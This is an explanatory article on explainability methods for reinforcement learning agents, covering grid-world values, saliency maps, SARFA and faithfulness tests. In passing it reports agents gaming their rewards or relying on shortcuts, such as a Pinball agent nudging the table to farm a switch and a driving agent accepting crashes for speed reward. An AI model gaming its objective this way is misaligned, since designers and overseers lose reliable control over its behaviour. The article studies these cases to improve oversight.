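# Explainability methods for reinforcement learning agents

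## What is there to explain about a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Such agents have mastered Atari video games, Go and StarCraft II, and researchers have applied the method to robotics, communication networks and finance. The agent's rules for acting are usually stored in a neural network that nobody can read directly. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make these agents' behaviour understandable to people. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) trace the recent interest to an explainable AI project at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The project began with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and later included reinforcement learning. The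 literature has grown quickly since then, and the review *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)* draws on ten earlier reviews and 189 studies from five years.

### A robot in a grid

Teachers often introduce the vocabulary with a robot in a grid. Gao (2021), in *Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1*, uses three rows of four cells, with a wall in one cell and two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. Nine cells are enough to show the main ideas:

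| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| Start | Pit | Goal |

At each step, the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of +1 for entering the goal and −1 for entering the pit, and either ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

A *state* is the information the agent receives about its situation at one time step, in this case the name of the cell it occupies. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions. Suppose that after training the robot always goes up from the start, right from D and E, and down from F. If it is in the top row, it goes right until it reaches C, then down.

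The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards usually discounted. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 does the discounting, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third move from now counts as 0.9² = 0.81, so a short route to the goal beats a long one. The *value* V of a state is the return the agent can expect from it by following its policy. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the return it can expect from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. One equation ties them together:

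Q(state, action) = expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The values are easiest to calculate backwards from the goal. In F, going down earns 1 at once, so Q(F, down) = 1. The policy goes down there, so F also has value 1. In E, going right earns nothing and leads to F, so Q(E, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while Q(E, down) = −1. One step further back, Q(D, right) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going up from D takes the robot the long way round, and the reward comes on the fifth move, so Q(D, up) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656.

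The robot turns right in D partly because the value of going right, 0.81, is higher than the value of going up, 0.656. Those values depend on the rewards that a designer chose and on how the floor behaves. If the floor in E is slippery, so that one move in ten from there ends in the pit whatever the robot tries to do, then Q(E, right) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.71 and Q(D, right) = 0.639, so going up is better. If the designer then halves the penalty for the pit, Q(D, right) rises to 0.684 and going right is better again.

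| Floor in E | Reward for the pit | Q(D, right) | Q(D, up) | Better action in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | −1 | 0.810 | 0.656 | Right |
| Slippery | −1 | 0.639 | 0.656 | Up |
| Slippery | −0.5 | 0.684 | 0.656 | Right |

If we see only that a robot turns right in D, we can't tell whether it does so because the floor is firm or because the penalty for falling into the pit is small. A full explanation of the turn has to mention both the reward and the environment.

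### What a deep network adds, and hides

The grid has seven cells from which the robot can move and four moves in each, so a table of 28 Q-values describes everything the agent has learned. An agent whose state is a video-game frame has far too many possible states for such a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the two most common designs. A deep Q-network takes a state and outputs a Q-value for every action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimization trains a network that outputs a probability for each action, and keeps each update small so that the policy does not change abruptly.

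Unlike a table, the network can respond sensibly to frames it has never encountered, but the reasons for its outputs are no longer visible. In the grid, anyone can trace the value 0.81 back to the goal through two multiplications. A deep Q-network also computes a value for each action, but it passes the whole frame through layers of weights that it uses for every other frame too, and no weight is labelled "pit" or "slippery".

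Image classifiers are opaque in the same way, and a decade of research has produced many tools for explaining them. An agent's choice in a single state looks like a classification, with the state as the image and the action as the label. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accepts that researchers can therefore apply many of those tools to agents, but it also describes what the tools miss. Unlike a classifier's output, an agent's actions affect the inputs it receives later. The robot is in E, for example, because it turned right in D. The causes of a decision can therefore lie in the agent's past or in the future it is heading for, as well as in the features of the present state.

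Delay makes this worse. If the robot slips into the pit from E, the mistake was arguably the turn it made a step earlier, in D. Working out which actions to credit or blame for an outcome is usually called *credit assignment*, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the environment may give no hint of the answer. Both the learning algorithm and anyone who wants to explain the result have to solve this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the agent never receives the correct action during training, only a reward that may be late, rare or noisy. Someone who sees a classifier label a dog as a cat knows that it is wrong, but an agent's odd move may be either a blunder or a good trick that no human had thought of.

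### One decision, a whole policy, or a habit

Two distinctions from explainable machine learning recur in work on reinforcement learning. A *local* explanation concerns one decision, such as the turn in D, and a *global* one concerns the whole policy. A *post hoc* explanation is computed after training for an agent that was not built to be readable. Other agents are readable by design, such as one whose policy is a small decision tree.

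Beyond this there is no agreed way to sort the methods, as Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, concedes before proposing another. Milani and colleagues have three categories: the features of a state that lead to an action, the training experiences or parts of the task that led to the present behaviour, and the agent's conduct over the long run. Cheng and colleagues have four levels, namely input features, critical states within an episode, influential training data, and the model itself when its structure is readable. Saulières, who covers more than 250 papers, asks first what a method explains (a policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and then how it does so. The same method can end up in quite different places:

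| Method | Milani and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, a picture of which input regions affect the output | Feature importance | Feature | Action |
| Finding the time steps that decided an episode's final reward | Learning process and task | State | Sequence |
| Decision-tree policy | Feature importance | Model | Policy |

People disagree about how to classify decision trees because a tree sets out the whole policy and also gives a reason for each action. The choice depends on which of these one thinks users want a tree for.

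Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, think that all such schemes leave out recurring patterns of behaviour, which people often want explained. Pooling three surveys, they count 192 papers that explain policies and 105 that explain single actions, compared with 11 on trajectories (the course of one episode), 17 on the learning process and 3 on the agent's objective. None of the methods lets a user pick out a recurring pattern and ask why it occurs. Their best example is a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of queries with *The Final Countdown*. Any single playing of the song is fine, so no single action contains a fault to explain. An explanation of the whole policy would also cover everything the system does properly, which would make the fault hard to find.

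Their remedy is to define a behaviour by a *behaviour measure* m(π), which is any function that takes a policy π and returns a higher number the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. The definition is meant to capture that a behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and is limited to certain situations. To measure tailgating, one collects observations in which the car is close behind another and averages the probability that the policy does anything other than slow down. In the grid, the measure of a tendency to skirt the pit could be the probability of turning right in D. Since such a measure needs only the policy's action probabilities on a fixed set of observations, a researcher can compute it without running the agent. The researcher can also calculate how each weight in the network raises or lowers the measure, and from there, in principle, which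 training experiences did so.

Rachum and colleagues trained an agent on a simulated highway, with a penalty of 1 for a crash and rewards of up to 0.4 per step for speed and 0.1 for keeping right. The agent first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over four million steps. Then it began to speed up and crash more often, because it gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the crashes. Rachum and colleagues defined a measure of this collision-prone driving, based on six hand-picked scenes, as a target for future explanation methods. *BXRL* poses the question of why the agent drives this way and sketches how three existing methods might be adapted to answer it, but implements none of them.

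The choice of observations looks like the weak point. If overtaking is measured only in scenes where the other car is 20 metres ahead, a policy that overtakes just as often but at 10 metres will get a low score. A policy's action probabilities may also be arbitrary in scenes it never reaches.

### What explanations are for

Different people need different things from an explanation. A developer debugging an agent wants to know which part of the reward, the training data or the network caused a fault, in enough detail to fix it. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent wants to know how it will act in untested situations. Milani and colleagues report that the difficulty of predicting and verifying behaviour is often an obstacle to real-world use. Operators need to learn when to rely on the agent and when to step in. Cheng and colleagues doubt that highlighted pixels or frames help non-technical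 people much, and recommend plain-language accounts of the agent's strategy.

Explanations can also help check what goal an agent has learned. The goal in the grid is always in the bottom right-hand corner, so a robot that has learned to reach the goal and a robot that has learned to reach that corner will behave identically until someone moves the goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tests whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. For agents trained from human preferences, the reward is itself the output of a learned network, so that network needs checking too.

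### Faithful and convincing explanations

"It went up to keep clear of the pit" would satisfy almost anyone who watched the robot leave the start, but whether it is true depends on what the robot would do if the pit were somewhere else. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language-processing software, calls an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of what the prediction is based on.

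Saulières describes a reinforcement learning method that is a clear example of this risk. People think aloud while performing the agent's task, and a network learns from the recordings to produce a sentence for any state and action. The sentences give the reasons a human player would have had, but nothing in the procedure ties them to the agent's computation. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalisations may increase people's trust without justifying it.

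An explanation's faithfulness to the model must be tested separately from its usefulness to people. Human ratings cannot test faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that showing people perform better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine software that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more sensible, so they trust the model at the right moments and make better decisions, even though those words had no effect on any output.

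Researchers mostly test faithfulness by removing what the explanation ranks as important to see whether the output changes, then removing what it ranks as unimportant to see whether the output stays the same. For agents, according to Cheng and colleagues, they usually disturb the features, time steps or training data that the explanation singles out and measure how far performance falls. If the explanation is itself a policy, such as a decision tree that imitates the network, they can count how often it chooses the same action as the network. High agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the goal-seeking robot and the corner-seeking robot agree in every state of the original grid even though they seek different things.

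*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg treat readability by design as a claim that also needs checking. They cite attention mechanisms, network components that weight parts of the input, which some researchers took to be readable before others cast doubt on what the weights revealed. They don't expect any method to pass every test, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They prefer measures of degree, which could show that a method is faithful enough to use for one model and task, or for one region of the inputs, even where it fails elsewhere.

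## Which parts of its input drove the agent's choice?

The robot in the grid receives the name of one cell as its state, so its input has no parts to compare. An agent that plays an Atari game receives a frame of thousands of pixels, most of which probably don't affect its next move. Saliency maps show how much each region of the frame affects the agent's output, and researchers calculate this effect in several ways. The output can be the value of the state, the Q-value of the chosen action, or the agent's preference for that action over the others, and this choice alone can make a region bright on one map and dark on another.

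### Gradients

The oldest of these methods comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a very simple classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a classifier, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far more complicated, but for images very close to a given image I₀ it behaves almost like a weighted sum:

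score(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂score/∂I at I₀

The weights w are the *gradient* of the score. Each pixel has one weight, which measures how fast the score changes as that pixel changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, computes all the weights in a single backward pass through the network. The map shows their absolute values, so a pixel counts as important if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. When the output is a list of numbers, such as one per action, the full table of gradients is called the Jacobian, so these maps are also called Jacobian saliency maps.

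*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) presented early saliency maps for an agent. Its network estimates the value V of a state separately from the *advantage* of each action, A = Q − V, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. One map was drawn from the gradient of V and another from the gradient of the best action's advantage. In the driving game Enduro, the value map was bright at the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the score display. The advantage map was almost blank when the road ahead was empty, since steering hardly mattered, and brightened when a car was immediately in front.

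A figure from the same paper shows why this separation matters. For an agent trained on the game Seaquest, the average value of a state was about 15, while the best action's Q-value exceeded the second-best by only about 0.04. A map of a raw Q-value may therefore show mostly what makes the agent's prospects good or bad in general, rather than why it preferred one action to another.

Gradient maps of agents are also hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) argue in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that this is because the pixel changes that would move the output fastest usually turn the frame into one that could never occur in the game. The map therefore may not match anything a player would recognise.

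### Blurring a patch of the frame

Greydanus and colleagues make a larger and more natural change instead. They blur a small patch of the frame and measure how much the agent's output moves. Earlier work on classifiers had covered patches with a grey square, but a square brings in edges and a colour of its own, and the network may react to those. For a frame I and a pixel (i, j), the blurred version is

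Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. M is a mask that is highest at (i, j) and fades over several pixels. The result looks like the blurred copy near (i, j) and like the original everywhere else. If the ball in Pong is at (i, j), the blur smears it, so the network has less precise information about where it is.

The agents in this study have one network with two outputs, a policy and an estimate of the state's value, so each frame gets two maps. With I′ for the blurred frame, the scores are

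S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π stands for the policy's *logits*, the raw scores (one per action) that a final softmax step turns into probabilities. The double bars stand for the sum of the squared changes in the logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities. They calculated a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80-by-80-pixel frame requires about 256 blurred frames rather than 6,400.

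*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* used saliency maps to examine a strong Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But as the ball approached, the policy map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent, using a precise series of moves that worked because the game was fully predictable.

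The map doesn't fully support that conclusion. The agent remembers earlier frames, but the method blurs only the current one. If the agent had worked out the ball's path from those earlier frames rather than memorising moves, the ball might look just as dark on the map.

The maps were perhaps more useful for debugging, where they gave the researchers something to check. Several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents ran into ghosts, and their maps were bright along the corridors but dark on the ghosts and on Pac-Man. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero rather than a penalty when a ghost caught it.

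### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether blur maps show what a policy depends on by training networks whose basis for choosing actions was already known. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame that gave away the action a strong expert agent was most likely to choose, then trained new networks to imitate the expert on these frames. They trained control networks the same way but with random hint pixels, so these networks could succeed only by using the game itself. When training stopped after three million frames, all the networks scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The blur maps differed clearly in all three games tested. They were bright on the hint pixels for networks that had learned to read them, and on parts of the game for the control networks.

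In a survey, 31 students at Oregon State University watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

| What the students saw | Chose the hint-reading agent | Chose the control agent | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency map | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

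The share of students who chose the sound agent rose from 35.5% (11 students) to 58.1% (18 students). Many said they switched after seeing that the other agent mainly used "the green dots". The students also said what they thought each agent was looking at. For the hint-reading agent, 67.7% named the ball when they had only the video, and the same share named the hint pixels once they had the maps.

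The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The fault was a single artificial cue in a fixed place, away from everything else on the screen. Even so, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the agent without the fault. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Real faults are also less regular than a row of dots, and nobody knows in advance where to look for them.

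### Hiding whole objects

A blur map leaves the viewer to work out which object each bright patch belongs to. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, hide entire objects instead. Their program finds the objects by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of, say, a ghost across the frame until it fits. It then paints over one object with the background colour and recalculates the Q-value of the action that the agent chose:

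w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive w means the action was worth more with the object present, and Iyer and colleagues call such an object "good". A negative w means the action would have been worth more without the object, as one would expect of a nearby ghost. The blur scores don't show this difference because they square every change. The computation needed for an object map grows with the number of objects rather than the number of pixels, so it is usually small. But someone has to supply the templates, which is easy for Ms. Pac-Man and much harder for a street filmed from a car.

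### SARFA: effects on the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explain Your Move* that both the blur method and object masking highlight things that have nothing to do with the agent's action. They show a chess position in which Stockfish, a strong chess program, moves a white bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it makes White's prospects much worse whatever White plays. The value of the position and the Q-value of every move therefore fall sharply, and both methods mark the queen as salient. Removing a black pawn on c6 does not affect how good bishop to b6 is, but it makes another move, bishop to b4, more attractive. This changes the policy, so a method that compares whole policies marks the pawn too.

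Their own method, SARFA (short for "specific and relevant feature attribution"), has a separate term for each problem. It begins by turning the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax, where â is the action the agent chose:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over all actions a

Then it removes a feature, which gives a changed state s′, and calculates how far the probability of the chosen action falls:

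Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If removing a feature lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the action probabilities don't change and Δp is zero, which solves the problem with the white queen.

For the pawn, SARFA sets the chosen action aside and applies the softmax to the remaining actions only, before and after the removal. It compares the two sets of probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which is zero when they are identical. From this it calculates

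K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the removal leaves the balance among the other actions alone, and it approaches 0 as that balance shifts. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low whenever either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Puri and colleagues tested this on 100 chess puzzles in which three expert players had marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move. The harmonic mean matched the experts' choices better than Δp or K alone, the ordinary average, the geometric mean or the smaller of the two. SARFA as a whole also matched the experts' choices better than the two older methods did. The maps therefore look right to strong players, but this tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

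### One decision, three scores

An invented example shows how much the methods differ. Suppose an agent in a video game can go left, stay or go right, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, so it goes left. The frame contains a spare-life icon, a coin on the left and an enemy on the right. We hide each object in turn, and we treat the Q-values as logits so that all three formulas apply.

| Hidden feature | New Q-values (left, stay, right) | Blur-method score | Object-masking score | Δp | K | SARFA |
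|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare-life icon | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin on the left | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Enemy on the right | 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

For the enemy, the blur formula gives ½ × (0² + 0² + 2²) = 2, and object masking gives 2 − 2 = 0. For SARFA, hiding the enemy lowers the probability of going left from 0.665 to 0.422, so Δp = 0.243. Between the other two actions, the probability of "stay" falls from 0.731 to 0.269, and that of "right" rises from 0.269 to 0.731. The divergence is 0.462, which makes K = 0.684. The SARFA score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, about 0.36.

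Under the blur method, a feature is important if hiding it changes the agent's output in any way, so the coin and the enemy tie. The icon scores nearly as much, even though hiding it doesn't change the probability of any action, because the method uses logits. If the same formula used probabilities, the icon would score 0 and the other two features would score 0.17 and 0.09.

Object masking treats a feature as important if removing it changes the return the agent expects from its chosen action. The spare-life icon counts as important because removing it lowers the expected return of going left, even though it lowers the expected return of every other action by the same amount. The enemy scores zero because the expected return of going left is 2 with or without it.

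In SARFA, a feature is important if the agent's preference for the chosen action depends on it and the balance among the other actions does not. Only the coin fits this definition well. In a gradient map, importance would instead mean the effect of a very slight change to each pixel, which we cannot calculate from the table.

It is debatable whether SARFA should mark down the enemy. With the enemy hidden, going right would be as good as going left, so the enemy is surely part of the reason the agent did not go right. Similarly, the pawn on c6 can be ignored when explaining what makes bishop to b6 a good move, but it is needed to explain why Stockfish did not prefer bishop to b4. Puri and colleagues' formula addresses what makes the chosen move good, rather than why the agent did not choose another.

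SARFA also depends on the scale of the Q-values. If we divide every Q-value in the example by ten, a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, makes the same choices. But the coin's score falls from 0.62 to 0.09, and K for the enemy rises from 0.68 to almost 1, so the penalty for disturbing other actions practically disappears. With gaps as small as those in Seaquest, the penalty might have very little effect. Another problem is that hiding a feature that counts against the chosen action makes Δp negative, which puts the score outside the range from 0 to 1 in which Puri and colleagues define it. Object masking handles such features by giving them a minus sign.

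### Forty chess players

Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people. They gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000 Elo, the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map from one of the three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
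| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did best with SARFA's maps, and they did worse with either of the rival maps than with none. The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", but according to its own table, players who had them solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map and took about 25 seconds longer. Players with the blur-method maps answered a little faster than players without a map but were wrong more often, which suggests that the highlighted pieces led them to pursue the wrong idea. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps confused people by marking several pieces unrelated to the tactic.

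A poor map can evidently do harm, but it is less clear that the study measures how well a map explains an agent. Each puzzle has one correct move, and a map that explains that move highlights the pieces involved, so a good map works as a hint. Players could benefit from the hint without learning how Stockfish chose its move. Stockfish is also an unusual subject, because the version in the study had not learned from reward. It chose moves by searching ahead and evaluating positions with a heuristic. SARFA can handle it because the method needs only a score for each move. The paper also shows SARFA maps for agents that did learn by reinforcement, in Go, chess and Atari games, but these are illustrations and were not part of the study with players.

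### Maps that need no perturbation

All the methods that hide something share certain blind spots, and Puri and colleagues list three. Hiding a piece cannot show the importance of an empty square, although in chess an open line is often the whole point of a move. Removing things can also create situations that the game does not allow, such as Pong without a paddle. And since these methods hide features one at a time, they can miss features that stand in for each other. If two pieces guard the same square, removing either one may change nothing, and both come out as unimportant. (Shapley values, a rule for sharing credit among features, deal with this by trying out combinations.)

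Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, without altering the input. As Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, each unit in the network passes its share of the output back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. A unit with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The process continues until it reaches the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original output. A gradient instead shows how the output would change if the pixels changed. Applied to an agent that played Atari Pinball at a superhuman level, the method gave maps that were bright at a few high-scoring switches and dark at the flippers. The researchers looked at the games and found that the agent never used the flippers. It nudged the virtual table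 so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch. On a real machine, this nudging would soon end the game with a "tilt".

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use the same technique to follow agents through training. They add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object and average over 50 frames, instead of inspecting single maps. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the relevance in agents that learned Q-values, and about 20% in agents trained by two methods that learn a policy directly. When the bricks were recoloured, the Q-value agents lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training, while the others were almost unaffected. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had little relevance for any of the agents, made no measurable difference.

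They also found a shortcut similar to the hint pixels in a task where nobody had planted one. A simulated human arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. Because the buttons never moved, the agent could rely on its sense of the arm's position and largely ignore what the buttons looked like. When the researchers trained new agents with buttons that changed position, those agents relied significantly more on seeing them.

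Other researchers build the map into the agent. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) adds an attention mechanism to an Atari agent. At every step, the agent's memory produces four queries, which are lists of numbers. The network compares each query with every cell in a 27-by-20 grid of visual features and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. For each query, it then computes a weighted sum of the cells' contents. The part of the network that chooses actions receives information about the frame only through these four sums, so the weights serve as the map. Setting every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero did not reduce the agent's scores in the four games tested, which indicates that the areas with low weights contributed little. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps "do not necessarily tell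 the whole story".

Attention maps call for caution partly because a cell in the grid does not correspond neatly to a patch of the screen. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that ordinary convolutional networks build each cell from overlapping windows. As a result, a single object can appear in several cells, and when the map is enlarged to fit the frame, its bright spots can sit beside the objects they should mark. Pham and Cangelosi's network computes its attention weights from windows that do not overlap, which keeps the map aligned with the frame, then passes the weighted features to conventional layers that learn more efficiently. The map accurately shows how much of each patch reaches those later layers, but how they use it is as hard to interpret as before.

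## How far can a saliency map be trusted?

People who look at a saliency map usually want to know more than which parts of the frame affect the agent's output, such as whether the agent is aiming at a target or avoiding an enemy. They have to guess what the agent does with the bright regions, and the guess can be wrong even if the map is accurate. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had made such guesses and tested three guesses of this kind by experiment.

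### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 relied on the interpretation that the agent was focusing on the bright regions. Forty also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One of those three concerned a Ms. Pac-Man agent whose maps suggested that it had memorised positions. The researchers put an extra pellet next to a route the agent knew from training, and the agent made its usual moves and did not eat the pellet.

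One untested claim is that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance", because the bright region moved from the cars to the mileage counter when 13 cars were left to overtake. Another is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that nobody could refute such a claim, because it is unclear what observation would count against "misunderstanding". Eight of the 46 claims come from Greydanus and colleagues. Their hint-pixel experiment tested the blur method itself, but they did not test the conclusions they drew from its saliency maps about strong agents, such as the claim that their Pong agent had memorised a series of moves.

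### Changing the game instead of the picture

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing them in a fixed form:

{X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {R}, resulting in {B}

X is a set of things on the screen, R is what the agent has learned to recognise, and B is a pattern of behaviour over many frames. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. A well-known claim is that they aim for the tunnel. In the fixed form, the claim is that the bricks (X) are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel (R), and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there (B). If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel in another part of the wall should be salient too.

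Blurring pixels cannot test that prediction because it cannot move the tunnel. A game program keeps a record of where everything is, which Atrey and colleagues call the game state, and draws each frame from it. The agent receives only the frame. Saliency methods alter the frame after the program has drawn it, so the result may be a picture that the game could never produce. If researchers instead move the tunnel in the game state and let the program redraw the frame, they get a valid Breakout screen in which only the tunnel has moved. They still have to avoid changing what they want to hold constant. For example, mirroring the whole screen keeps the relation between ball, paddle and tunnel, but teleporting the player's character may alter several relevant things at once.

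Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They tested one claim about Breakout and two about Amidar, using gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

A Breakout experiment shifted the wall sideways together with its tunnel. The tunnel became less salient when shifted left and more salient when shifted right. Because the paddle was on the right, the experiment also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's saliency therefore depended on its position as well as on its being a tunnel, which is good evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them, and some of the shifted walls may have been unlike any it met in training. The experiment also measured only saliency, not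 where the agent sent the ball, so it did not test whether the agent aims at tunnels.

In Amidar, the player's character has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the character, possibly because the game is predictable enough that an agent could memorise a route and use the score to track its progress. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every so often, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four reduced the agent's reward to varying degrees, typically because the character died early. But the saliency of the score display over the first 1,000 steps followed almost the same course as in a normal game.

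For object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the highest of these accounts for less than 8% of the variation. (The paper's text calls all but one of the correlations statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. With this much data, a weak correlation can easily be significant.)

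The map correctly indicated that the agent depended on the score, as the loss of reward confirms. But it did not show how the agent used the score, and anyone monitoring the agent through its maps would have noticed little change while its performance collapsed.

In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to light up on saliency maps, suggesting that the agent had learned to spot and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, object-masking maps showed a significant correlation between distance and saliency for only two of the five enemies. One was brighter when near (−0.275) and the other when far away (0.119). Blur maps showed a weak correlation for all five, between −0.19 and −0.32, so Atrey and colleagues overstate the case when they report none for this method. But when they moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations with object-masking saliency fell to between −0.063 and 0.039. For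 blur maps, only one enemy still showed a significant effect, and it was weak. Bringing an enemy closer did not reliably make it brighter, so something else that tends to vary with distance during play probably explains the correlations.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool", useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers must then test by other means. They add that their tests work best on agents without memory, because an agent that remembers earlier frames may react to the repeated interventions themselves.

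In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Pong. The agents' saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agents' scores dropped to the level of random play, even though the ball was still in view. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 0.99, and the agents had apparently learned to rely on the paddle. The maps correctly marked the opponent as relevant, but a viewer would naturally assume that the agent was watching the opponent in order to beat it, when it was using the opponent to locate the ball.

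### Pictures the agent has never seen

Most perturbation methods assume that hiding part of a frame removes information. But the altered frame is also unlike those the agent was trained on, so the network's output for it may mean very little.

Even blurring, a gentler change than a grey square, can add something to the image that the agent reacts to. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained simulated robot arms to reach for a target seen through a camera. Some agents mistook the blurred patch for the target. The map is then bright at that spot because of the blur, and what the blur covered may not have mattered. They instead averaged many frames from test episodes and filled each hidden patch with the matching piece of the average. This roughly shows the agent what it would expect to see there, and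 it removed visible artefacts from the maps. The method works well for a fixed camera, but in a game where the whole scene scrolls, the average frame would presumably be smeared.

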